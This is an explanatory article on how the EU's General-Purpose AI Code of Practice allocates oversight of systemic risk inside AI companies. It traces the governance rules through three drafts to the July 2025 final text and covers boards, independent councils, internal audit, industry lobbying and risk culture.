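# Board and independent oversight of systemic risk under the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

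## What the AI Act requires, and how companies divide responsibility for risk

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all developers of general-purpose AI models. The third, on safety and security, is relevant only to the "small number of providers" of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page.

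Part of the Code's safety chapter covers who within a company oversees the risks from a model, who manages them, who monitors them, and who checks that the others are doing their jobs. In banking and many other industries, a board of directors oversees risk, and auditors who answer to the board do the checking. Whether an AI company in Europe must do the same depends partly on the Act, which binds every provider, and partly on the Code, which binds only its signatories.

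### Article 55 and the models it covers

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* that a model can fall into this class in two ways. The first is by having capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The second is by being designated by the Commission, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

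All providers of general-purpose models have to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists them. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has added four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and document the results;
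- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, marketing or using the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, and where appropriate to national authorities;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 places its duties on the provider as a whole, and the provider decides who inside the company carries them out. The article does not mention boards, committees or any other feature of company structure.

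The Act comes closest to the subject in Recital 114, which the European Commission reproduces in its online AI Act Explorer. The recital says that providers should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks, for example through "risk-management policies, such as accountability and governance processes". It mentions governance only as an example, and recitals record the legislators' reasons for a law. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site, explains that a recital has no binding force by itself, though courts and regulators use it to interpret the articles. Recital 114 therefore supports an argument that sound risk mitigation includes some internal governance, but not that the governance has to involve a board.

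### A law that does name the management body

EU legislators have also written board-level duties on systemic risk into the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services. Its special rules for very large platforms and search engines start with a risk assessment, in which the companies must identify and analyse systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services, including algorithms (Peers, 2026).

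Article 41 of that law requires each company to set up a compliance function that is independent of its operations. The head of compliance must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the "management body", a term the Code's drafters later borrowed. The head may warn that body about risks and cannot be removed without its approval. The management body must "define, oversee and be accountable for" the arrangements that keep compliance independent, including the division of responsibilities inside the company, the prevention of conflicts of interest and the sound management of systemic risk. At least once a year, it must approve and review the company's strategies and policies for taking up, managing, monitoring and mitigating those risks. It must also give enough time to risk management, take an active part in decisions about it and ensure that it has adequate resources.

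The AI Act followed two years later, and Article 55 has no counterpart to any of this. Legislators may have had a template available and chosen not to use it. The gap could also be an oversight, because negotiators settled most of the rules on general-purpose AI hurriedly, in closed talks late in the process. Either way, a company breaches Article 55 as worded if it assesses or mitigates systemic risk badly, whoever was in charge, but not merely because its board never discussed that risk.

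### What signing the Code does

Any rules about company governance had to come from the Code. Article 56 of the EU AI Act tasks the AI Office with encouraging codes of practice, which should cover, among other things, the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risks. The measures must be proportionate to the risks, and a code may contain key performance indicators "as appropriate". This wording is broad enough for a code to specify who manages risk and who oversees those managers, but it does not require a code to do so.

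The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups and draft the Code. One group dealt with risk management and governance within providers. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session in autumn 2024, and participants commented on three drafts before the chairs delivered the final text.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Under Article 55, providers may rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised European standard exists. The Code gained this role on 1 August 2025, when the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed it as adequate. Following the Code is a recognised way to show compliance, but the Commission can still conclude, on the facts, that a company has fallen short. A harmonised standard offers stronger legal protection, because a company that follows one is presumed to meet its legal duties to the extent the standard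 covers them.

Companies that do not sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which they can design themselves and the Commission then assesses. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, while non-signatories must report their own measures and may face more requests for information. This difference matters more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act also gives the Commission two stronger tools that do not depend on companies signing. It may grant a code "general validity" throughout the EU, and it could have imposed common rules if no adequate code had been ready by August 2025.

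### One board or two

"Management body" is a deliberately neutral term, because companies in different countries have different leadership structures. Article 41 of the Digital Services Act refers to the body's "supervisory and managerial functions". The managerial, or executive, function is running the company, and the supervisory function is overseeing the people who run it.

Microsoft, like other US companies, has one board of directors. The chief executive sits on it alongside outside directors, whose main job is to oversee the executives. Siemens, under German company law, has a managing board that runs the company and a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managing board. Nobody may sit on both. A rule that gives oversight to "the management body in its supervisory function" can apply to either company, but it does not guarantee that the overseers are equally separate from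 the executives, since in some one-board companies the chief executive also chairs the board.

### The Three Lines model

Below the board, companies need people to manage risk day to day and people to check that work. The best-known way to divide these jobs is the Three Lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, set out in a 2020 position paper. The Code's drafters drew on the model in their drafts, and its outline is still visible in the final Measure 8.1.

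In the paper's account, the governing body, usually the board, answers to shareholders, employees, regulators and others with a stake in the organisation. It decides how much risk to accept, and gives management the authority and resources to run the organisation.

The first line consists of the people who make and deliver the product, together with support staff such as human resources. They take risks in their work and remain responsible for managing those risks. They report to the governing body through management, typically via the chief executive.

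The second line consists of specialists who help with risk: compliance officers, information-security teams, quality assurance and sometimes a whole risk department. They advise, monitor and challenge the first line and, like it, belong to management. Some regulators require a chief risk officer or chief compliance officer to have a direct line to the governing body as well, as Article 41 does for the head of compliance. Even then, the IIA considers the second line "never fully independent from management", because its advice and challenges feed into management's own decisions.

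The third line is internal audit, a team inside the organisation that examines whether governance and risk management are adequate and work in practice. It shares its findings with management but is accountable first to the governing body, because managers who controlled the auditors' budget, work plan and careers could punish them for unfavourable findings. The IIA therefore gives the governing body the power to hire and fire the chief audit executive, approve and fund the audit plan, and meet the chief audit executive without managers present. Auditors also have to stay out of decisions they may later review. If the chief audit executive takes over part of the compliance work, the governing body needs someone else to check that part.

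The lines are roles and need not match departments. One person can hold both first-line and second-line duties, which is common in small organisations. External auditors and regulators are outside the scheme and add a further check.

On 8 July 2026 the IIA replaced this paper with a new one, announced in its *Statements of Position* and written mainly for boards. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure is unchanged. The IIA also issued a companion paper on risk management that day. *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), by the risk-software company Protecht, warns that auditors could use the companion paper to move into work that second-line teams commonly do, and that the proposed safeguards do not resolve every concern about auditors reviewing their own work.

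### Applying the model to AI developers

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has done much of the work of applying the model to AI. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) addresses the problem that it is often unclear whether researchers, lawyers or a governance team are responsible for an AI system's risks. In Schuett's proposal, the first line starts with the managers in charge of individual AI products or, at a research lab, the senior researchers who lead individual projects. Responsibility then rises through middle managers to the executive in charge of technology or research. These people would identify risks (for example, with incident databases), estimate them (with penetration tests, among other methods), reduce them (by fine-tuning a model or restricting access to it) and report the remaining risks to the board. A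 chief risk officer would report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

When Schuett looked at public documents in 2022, neither the big technology companies nor the smaller AI labs appeared to have adopted the model, though the big companies all seemed to have internal auditors.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), also by Schuett, covers the third line in detail. It distinguishes two activities that people often call auditing. An outside group that tests a model for dangerous capabilities audits the model, while internal audit, in the corporate sense, examines the company's risk management. Suppose a developer has promised to test each new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The research team runs the tests, and a risk team questions whether they were hard enough. An internal auditor would check whether the tests happened when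 company policy required them, whether the risk team had the access it needed, and whether the results reached the board in a form the directors could understand.

According to Schuett, auditors could find risk practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the current level of risk, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett concedes that audit also slows things down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on the auditors' ability to spot ineffective practices. This last limitation is serious because the field's risk practices are new.

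A later paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), considers how far auditors should look beyond model evaluations, how much technical information they need, whether they should be employees or outsiders, and how often they should report. Outsiders may be more independent, but hiring them means showing them company secrets. The paper presents internal audit as a way to help companies meet their responsibilities under the Code, and leaves to future research exactly how to divide responsibility between auditors, safety teams, external evaluators and the board.

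### Does it work?

The model is popular. Schuett's 2022 paper cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% said their organisation followed the model. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said the same, as did 96% of those at financial institutions.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. Some research covers internal audit alone. In a survey of heads of audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the survey measured perceptions rather than actual risk. A study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark linked first-line and second-line practices to better financial performance, which is weak evidence about harm to people outside the company.

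Banks' experience also raises doubts about the three-lines model. According to Protecht, the UK's financial regulator observed in 2003 that many firms had already adopted it. Widespread failures of risk management contributed to the financial crisis four years later, and regulators responded by recommending the model more strongly. Critics of its use in finance, summarised by Schuett, argue that first-line staff have incentives to favour profit over caution, and that second-line staff are too close to them or lack the expertise to challenge them. The second line may also see only what the first line chooses to show it, and several layers of control can leave everyone assuming that somebody else is in charge. *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from the financial markets standards body FMSB, makes the related point that adding half-lines between the main ones can dilute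 or fragment responsibility.

Schuett replies that the model's past failures and its popularity are both only weak evidence of how well it works. The companies that failed may have implemented it poorly, and others may use it out of habit. Better evidence is hard to get because researchers cannot run randomised trials on a bank's structure, and each company builds its three lines differently. The proposed alternatives, with four or five lines, are more complicated and far less widely used. Schuett thinks the useful question is how to implement the model well.

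This defence is reasonable, but if everything depends on implementation, an organisation chart with three lines on it is poor evidence that a company has its risks under control. People who work with the three lines model tend to agree. *The three lines of defence*, published by the UK's internal audit institute (the Chartered IIA), calls the model "not a silver bullet" and adds that much depends on the auditors' standing and resources. FMSB warns that a poor culture undermines even well-designed frameworks. Even solid findings from banking might also not carry over to AI developers, because these companies are built around research and their products pose broader risks than most.

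## Three drafts and the dispute over them, November 2024 to June 2025

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the working group on governance, with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung as vice-chairs. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the chairs of the four working groups published three drafts of the Code. The rules on who should oversee systemic risk inside a company changed substantially with each draft.

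### First draft: the board "or equivalent"

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 14 November, covered the subject in a few lines. Measure 15 would have committed signatories to "adequate ownership regarding systemic risk at all organizational levels". They would have had to give someone at executive level the responsibility and resources to address systemic risks, and to make sure that the board "(or equivalent)" oversaw those risks, for example through a risk committee.

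Measure 16 added a yearly assessment of each company's Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes how the company handles systemic risk. The company would check whether the Framework was adequate and whether it was being followed, and present the findings to its board or equivalent.

The chairs described this draft as "light in detail". They planned to add key performance indicators (KPIs) to help show whether a company had met a commitment. They also asked whether the governance rules should vary with a company's size, and whether Measure 15 needed more examples of compliance. Participants had two weeks to comment and sent 354 submissions.

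### Second draft: risk officers, committees and auditors

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 19 December, replaced "board" with "management body" in Commitment 14. It asked signatories to allocate responsibility within that body, "both in its management and supervisory functions", as well as in product and development teams. Companies would have to distinguish between people whose work may create systemic risk, people who oversee and support risk management, and people who independently check it, a division close to the Three Lines model. The draft also encouraged signatories, without committing them, to promote a healthy risk culture, for example by rewarding staff for caution and for flagging risks.

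Most of the detail was in a list of "potential" KPIs. For companies above small or medium size, these included:

- a Chief Risk Officer or equivalent, with a well-staffed risk team;
- a group within the supervisory function, such as an audit or risk committee, with the responsibility and resources to oversee systemic risk management;
- an internal audit function that reports directly to that group.

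Smaller companies could put one executive in charge of risk management and would not need internal auditors. In companies of any size, the overseers would receive at least all the information the company documented for regulators. This matters because directors can hardly supervise their own managers if they know less than the regulator does.

The chairs explained that they had taken "management body" from Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, and that they wanted more flexible wording that would also suit companies "without distinct board and executive functions". In the same round of comments, some stakeholders, whom the chairs did not name, had suggested stronger oversight measures such as internal audit. The chairs added the KPIs in response, which made the expectations attached to the commitment more specific.

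Commitment 15 made the assessments more frequent. A company would check the adequacy of its Framework within four weeks of notifying the AI Office about a model, or every six months, whichever came sooner. Six months after releasing a model, it would also check whether it had followed the Framework. It would report the results of both checks to the management body in its supervisory function. The company's own staff could carry out the checks, and one KPI was that they "yield a positive result". That is a weak test when a company assesses itself, although another KPI proposed a positive assessment from an external auditor.

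### Third draft: one way to comply among several

In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March, the chairs dropped the KPIs and told participants not to expect them in the final text. Commitment II.10 now covered defining responsibilities, providing resources and promoting a healthy risk culture, which had not previously been a commitment.

Measure II.10.1 named the four responsibilities that appear in the final Code: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Companies would divide these "as appropriate" across several levels, from operational teams up to the supervisory side of the management body. A company could use "another appropriate independent body (such as a council or board)" in place of that supervisory side. This alternative was already in the text four months before the final version. The chairs wrote that they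 had wanted to accommodate different types of organisation. The Measure did not specify what made such a body independent, or whom it had to be independent of.

The third draft also introduced a presumption of fulfilment, which a company could earn in two ways. It could follow any one of four existing documents: the general risk-management standard ISO 31000, the AI risk standard ISO/IEC 23894, part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, or the Three Lines model. Otherwise, it could meet all of the following conditions, with lighter versions for small companies:

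- **Oversight:** a specific committee of the management body in its supervisory function, such as a risk or audit committee, oversees systemic risk management.
- **Ownership:** the executives in charge of research or products manage the systemic risks that come from that work, and assign parts of the job to operational managers.
- **Support and monitoring:** another executive, such as a Chief Risk Officer, supports and monitors this work and has no responsibility for research or product development.
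- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit reports on whether the work is adequate, with the help of an audit team that is independent of the executives.

A board committee was now required only for one optional route to the presumption. A company with an independent council as its overseer could still comply with the Measure, but it could not use this list to earn the presumption, because the list required the overseer to be a committee of the management body. The route through existing standards was less demanding. The Three Lines model, for instance, assumes a governing body and internal auditors but does not require a board committee on systemic risk.

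The chairs said some stakeholders had found the second draft "too prescriptive", partly because they had read the KPIs as compulsory, which the chairs had not intended. The misreading was understandable, because the chairs had described multiple KPIs for a severe risk in that draft's drafting plan as a way of "requiring providers" to act on it. Stakeholders had also commonly asked which existing standards would count as compliance.

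Two shorter measures completed the commitment. Under Measure II.10.2, management bodies would monitor whether the people responsible for systemic risk had enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure II.10.3 described a healthy risk culture as one in which those people are not too eager to take risks, too averse to them, or ignorant of them. Possible signs included anonymous surveys in which staff said they felt comfortable raising concerns. Companies that followed certain existing standards would again be presumed to have complied.

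The chairs also moved the general check of the Framework from every six months to every 12 months, or sooner after a material change. Providers had complained of paperwork, and many wanted assessments after significant changes instead of on fixed dates. The results of the check would reach the supervisory function or the independent body within five business days.

They also removed the separate check on whether the company had followed its Framework. Companies would instead address this in updates to the Model Report, a document about each model for the AI Office, which were required only after a material change. Directors would have lost a scheduled report on whether managers had followed the company's own rules. The yearly check covered only whether there was strong reason to expect managers to follow them over the next 12 months.

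In April 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, turned the draft into a template for a company policy, titled *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*. The template's entry on responsibilities has four short statements, with blanks for the names of the committee and the executives. METR meant the template as an illustration, not as its view of an ideal policy. Still, a company could fill in the blanks without revealing how often the committee met, what information it received or whether it had ever disagreed with management.

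### What companies objected to

Companies and trade associations criticised the drafts on many grounds. The strongest criticism of the governance rules came from a group of model providers in a joint response to the second draft, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. The paper is marked confidential and does not list the companies that endorsed it, but Germany's public register of lobbyists shows that Google's German subsidiary registered it after sending it to the federal digital ministry on 25 February 2025, two weeks before the third draft appeared (Lobbyregister, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung*, 2025).

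The companies called Commitment 14 and its KPIs "overly prescriptive and cumbersome" and wanted to decide for themselves how to allocate responsibilities. They argued that the Code should not mandate internal approaches to risk management, "including reporting lines and corporate audit functions". They did not mention boards, but their objection would cover a rule that internal auditors must report to a board committee.

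They also argued that the governance commitments went beyond the intent of the AI Act. Article 55 does not address company structure, which gives their argument some support, but a code that merely repeated the Act would do little to help companies show that they comply with it.

The complaint that the draft imposed one structure on very different companies is only partly fair. The KPIs allowed for an "equivalent" to the Chief Risk Officer, named the audit or risk committee only as an example, and set lighter requirements for small companies. But they gave larger companies no alternative to an internal audit function, which could have been a real change for a fast-growing AI lab without one.

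In a third argument, about staff time, the companies said the assessments in Commitment 15 would "divert critical resources from actual risk mitigation efforts". They wanted to scrap the check on whether a company had followed its Framework and cut assessments to once a year. The concern about staff time is plausible if safety researchers have to write reports every six months, but it is a weaker argument against a board committee, whose members would not otherwise be doing safety research.

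Microsoft also objected to the six-monthly assessments, which it said would produce "redundant documentation". Its two-page paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, carries no company name, but Lobbyregister (2025) lists it under the registration number of Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, which sent it to Germany's economics ministry on 10 February 2025. The paper does not mention boards, risk officers or internal audit. Microsoft may have left them out because large listed companies already have audit committees and internal auditors, so these rules would have changed little for it. Their absence from such a short paper does not show that Microsoft approved of the rules.

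An industry paper on the third draft, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, also does not discuss responsibility inside companies. The five-page paper, which bears no company's name, includes detailed complaints about external assessors and the qualifications of staff who evaluate models. By then the KPIs were gone and companies could rely on an existing standard, so they had less reason to object to Commitment II.10.

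Industry associations focused on paperwork. Twelve digital associations called the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step and found its reporting obligations too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German industry federation (BDI) also complained about costly reporting and compliance in *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

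Companies put more effort into resisting frequent assessments and outside access to their models than into resisting board oversight. One group of providers did oppose any rules on how companies divide responsibility, and the chairs then loosened those rules. But in the joint position paper, the providers called the terms of outside access "a red line" and used no such language about Commitment 14.

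The extent of the companies' influence is harder to establish. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, concluded that Big Tech had "structural advantages from early on in the process", as reported in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs from the first round, though civil society groups could take part in the working groups and comment on every draft. The providers' access does not prove that lobbying changed the governance rules, and the same process had earlier produced the KPI on internal audit.

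### Independent directors, assessors and regulators

Calls for "independent" oversight of AI companies can mean different things. An independent body inside a company oversees its managers. An outside assessor tests a model or reviews the evidence about its risks. A public supervisor such as the AI Office enforces the law, and could in principle also decide whether a company may release a model.

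Stakeholders asked the chairs for internal audit and stronger oversight in late 2024. Schuett, who had argued for internal audit at AI developers the year before, is the clearest named advocate of internal oversight. But the fiercest dispute was over outside assessors.

The first draft would have committed signatories to ensuring "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or third-party evaluators. Providers replied that there were too few mature evaluators and that such testing could be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared a "de facto pre-approval regime", in which a company would in effect need an outsider's permission to release a model. Other stakeholders insisted on mandatory external testing before release. The chairs did not identify these stakeholders, so it is unclear how much of this demand came from safety groups, academics or other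 civil society organisations.

The chairs sought a compromise in the second draft. A company would need an outside assessor only for risks where it lacked the expertise to assess them itself, or where it could not show that its model was no more dangerous than those already on the EU market. If it searched in good faith and found nobody suitable, it could rely on its own staff and explain why. The chairs stressed that companies could disagree with an assessor's recommendations and would not have to submit the results until they released the model.

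This did not satisfy the providers. In their joint paper, they asked for external assessment to be optional and encouraged by the Code only when both conditions applied. They also wanted assessors to test models only through an interface, without access to the models' inner workings, and to be barred from publishing their results.

The chairs proposed stricter rules on external assessment in the third draft. From 2 November 2025, signatories would have to obtain external assessments of all identified systemic risks before releasing a model. They could skip this step if the model was derived from one already shown to be safe, or was similarly safe to another model on the market that met certain conditions. Signatories would have to use "best efforts" to find an assessor, for instance through a public call lasting at least two weeks, but could turn down anyone who refused to protect confidential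 information. If they found no one, they would have to account for the added uncertainty when judging whether the risk was acceptable.

After release, companies would also have to give outside researchers access to their models and not retaliate legally against those who followed the rules. Industry opposition continued. The unsigned paper on the third draft noted that Recital 114 of the AI Act allows either internal or external testing, and again asked for outside assessment to be voluntary.

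The chairs had thus relaxed the rules on a company's internal structure while tightening those on outside testing. Neither is a good substitute for the other. An outside assessor may find that a model can help someone build a weapon, but the company still needs people with the authority to act on that finding, and others who will notice if they don't.

The drafts gave less of a role to a public supervisor with the power to approve models. The first draft would have made companies describe when their decisions would "require authorisation from external actors", possibly including the AI Office. After comments on that draft, the chairs clarified that companies did not have to involve outsiders in these decisions and only had to disclose whether they did. In March, after further complaints, the chairs added that the AI Office would not necessarily have any role in assessing models before release.

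Some civil society groups focused on the Code as public regulation. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, responded to the third draft by comparing general-purpose models to car engines. She argued that it makes sense to set safety standards for an engine instead of certifying every vehicle that contains it. This analogy supports common safety standards for models, whatever the structure of the company that makes them.

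### Parliament and the AI Office

In spring 2025, seven members of the European Parliament who had helped lead its work on the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports their alarm that assessing and mitigating various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". They were concerned with which risks companies had to address, not with who inside a company should oversee the work.

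The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) mentions model evaluations, incident reporting and cybersecurity in its summary of the safety rules, but not boards or internal audit. The AI Office promised separate guidance on matters including who counts as a provider, what happens when another company modifies a model, and how the open-source exemption works, but announced none on company governance. The chairs gave participants until 30 March to comment on whether Commitment II.10 was still unsuitable for some types of organisation.

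## The final text of July 2025: boards, independent bodies, risk culture and whistleblowers

The chairs revised the text again after the third draft. Commitment 8 in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains the rules on responsibility for systemic risk. It keeps the third draft's three parts, on responsibilities, resources and risk culture, each with its own Measure.

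### Four responsibilities, five levels

Measure 8.1 starts with the four responsibilities named in the third draft. Oversight covers the company's processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Ownership means managing the risks, including the response to serious incidents, a duty the chairs added in the final text. Support and monitoring means helping with the risk processes and monitoring them. Assurance means reporting on whether those processes are adequate, either to the management body in its supervisory function or to "another suitable independent body (such as a council or board)".

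Signatories have to define all four responsibilities and can add others. The Measure lists the four after the word "includes", and under the Code's Glossary, "including" and its variants introduce the minimum required.

The company then allocates the responsibilities across five levels, "as suitable" for its structure and complexity:

- the management body in its supervisory function, or another suitable independent body;
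- the management body in its executive function;
- relevant operational teams;
- internal assurance providers, such as internal auditors, "if available";
- external assurance providers, such as third-party auditors, "if available".

Because of the words "if available", a signatory does not have to set up an internal audit department or hire outside auditors. Someone must still provide assurance, but the Measure does not specify who should do so in a company without auditors.

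The first three levels have no such qualifier. This suggests that every signatory must involve either its supervisory directors or an independent body, although a company might argue that "as suitable" gives it more freedom. The definition of assurance would be harder to avoid, since it requires that one of the two receive the reports.

### What counts as independent

The Glossary defines "independent external", the Code's term for outside evaluators, but not "independent" on its own or "suitable independent body". Outside evaluators must not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. A council that a company sets up and pays for would have difficulty meeting this definition, so this is probably not the right test for the councils in Measure 8.1.

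The Glossary's entry on the management body provides a more sensible test. It describes the supervisory function as "overseeing and monitoring executive decision-making", so a council that replaces that function should at least be independent of the executives whose decisions it reviews. One of the Code's recitals supports this reading, because it states that signatories should interpret every Measure in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

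But this is an interpretation, and a company could defend a looser one. The chairs had said in the drafting plan of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Measures should be "robust against misspecification or any attempts of circumvention". Leaving such an important term undefined makes that harder.

### The presumption of fulfilment

A signatory is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1 if it meets four conditions, "as appropriate for the systemic risks" from its models. Under the third draft, it could also gain this presumption by following ISO 31000 or the Three Lines model, but the final text removed that option. A recital states only that signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" where these cover the same ground.

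The oversight condition changed the most. The third draft's list accepted only oversight by a specific committee of the management body in its supervisory function, such as a risk or audit committee. The final text also lets a company assign oversight to one or more suitable independent bodies, so a large company can qualify for the presumption without giving any board committee a role in systemic risk. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger, may assign oversight primarily to one supervisory member of the management body.

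The ownership condition has not changed in substance. The executives in charge of research or products manage the resulting risks and assign parts of the job to operational managers. The condition has no lighter version for smaller companies.

The support and monitoring condition also keeps its main rule, which assigns the job to at least one member of the management body in its executive function. That member "must not also be responsible" for research, product development or similar work. The rule prevents executives from monitoring risks they have a commercial reason to play down. SMEs and small mid-caps need one executive with the monitoring task, but their version does not repeat the ban on combining it with such work.

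Assurance can come from a head of internal audit or a "relevant sub-committee", among others. An internal audit function "or equivalent" must support this work, with external assurance as appropriate. The third draft also required the auditors to be organisationally independent of the executives and to follow industry best practice, but the final text requires only that internal assurance activities be "appropriate". In smaller companies, the management body in its supervisory function can periodically assess the risk processes itself, for example by approving the company's assessment of its Framework.

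### An invented company

Suppose a large AI developer has no board risk committee and no internal audit. Its Head of Research chairs an internal safety council and manages the vice-president for safety.

The company can meet the ownership condition if the Head of Research is an executive member of the management body and has assigned parts of the work to operational managers.

It probably fails on oversight. Without a board committee, it has to argue that the council is a suitable independent body, but the council's chair, the Head of Research, runs the research the council is supposed to oversee. The argument would be much stronger if an outside director or expert chaired the council and the Head of Research attended only to answer questions.

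It is less clear whether the company meets the condition on monitoring. The vice-president does not run research or product development, so the company respects the ban on combining the jobs. However, the condition requires a member of the management body, and a vice-president who works under the Head of Research may well not be one. The Code is confusing on this point because it gives a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework" as an example, while the Glossary defines the management body as a formal corporate organ, which would not normally include vice-presidents.

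Even if the AI Office accepted the vice-president's rank, the Head of Research could still influence the vice-president's pay, promotion and budget, a problem the condition does not address. The ban prevents one person from holding both jobs, but does not explicitly prevent the holder of one from working for the holder of the other.

The company fails on assurance unless it has an equivalent of internal audit, such as a team in its legal department that reviews the risk processes and reports to the board. The safety council could not credibly do this job too, because it would be reporting to itself.

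The company therefore does not qualify for the presumption, which requires all four conditions. If it were small enough for the lighter rules, it could qualify fairly easily. One director could oversee systemic risk, the supervisory directors could approve the Framework assessment, and an executive, perhaps even the Head of Research, could take on the monitoring.

### Why missing the presumption is not a breach

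Meeting the four conditions is enough to fulfil Measure 8.1, but it is not the only way. When the chairs introduced the presumption in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they described the listed routes as "specific (though not exclusive)", and the final wording works the same way. A company without the presumption can still show that it has defined the four responsibilities clearly and allocated them suitably. It must describe the allocation in its Framework, which it gives to the AI Office unredacted, and keep track of key risk management decisions so that it can show them to the AI Office on request.

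The invented company may still fall short of the main part of the Measure. Nobody there provides assurance, and if the council is not independent and the board receives no reports, there is also no suitable body to receive it. The company could fix this without creating a committee or an audit department, for example by having an outside firm review its processes and report to the full board. That might satisfy the Measure, although the company would still not have the presumption.

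Fulfilling the Measure also does not settle whether a company complies with the AI Act. Under the Code's own objectives, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore went too far in describing the Code as offering a "presumption of conformity" with the Act.

### The four versions compared

The table shows how the main rules changed. "Binding" here means binding on companies that sign.

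| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees | Board "or equivalent" | Management body in its supervisory function | That function or another independent body | Same choice, and either can earn the presumption |
| Named officers | None | Chief Risk Officer or equivalent in larger companies | Chief Risk Officer and head of internal audit, as examples | Same examples, plus a safety vice-president |
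| Internal audit | Not mentioned | In larger companies, reporting to the overseers | "Where available"; one route to the presumption requires it | "If available"; the presumption also accepts an equivalent |
| Framework assessment | Every year | Every six months or sooner | Every 12 months or sooner | Every 12 months or sooner |
| Binding or exemplary | Board-level oversight binding, risk committee an example | Allocation binding, officers and audit in potential KPIs | Allocation binding, detailed conditions optional | Allocation binding, detailed conditions optional |

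The chairs restored the check on whether a company has followed its Framework as part of the yearly assessment, a change towards stronger oversight that is easy to miss in the row on assessments. The company must now record any failure to follow the Framework and the reasons for it. If these point to future lapses, it must also draw up a plan to prevent them.

However, Measure 1.3, which governs this assessment, does not specify who in the company receives it, and the final text drops the third draft's five-day deadline. Directors may still see the results through the assurance process.

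### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 keeps the third draft's rule that management bodies oversee the resources given to the people responsible for systemic risk.

The management body has to be involved here, because the Code does not offer an independent council as an alternative. But the Measure does not specify the supervisory function, so the executives could apparently do this job, even though they also decide how much staff and computing power goes to product development.

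Under Measure 8.3, signatories promote a healthy risk culture and take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The Code gives seven indicators of such a culture:

- leaders set the tone, for example by clearly explaining the Framework to staff;
- people can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them;
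- staff who assess and mitigate risk have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking;
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the Framework;
- staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports;
- the company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes it easy to find;
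- the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

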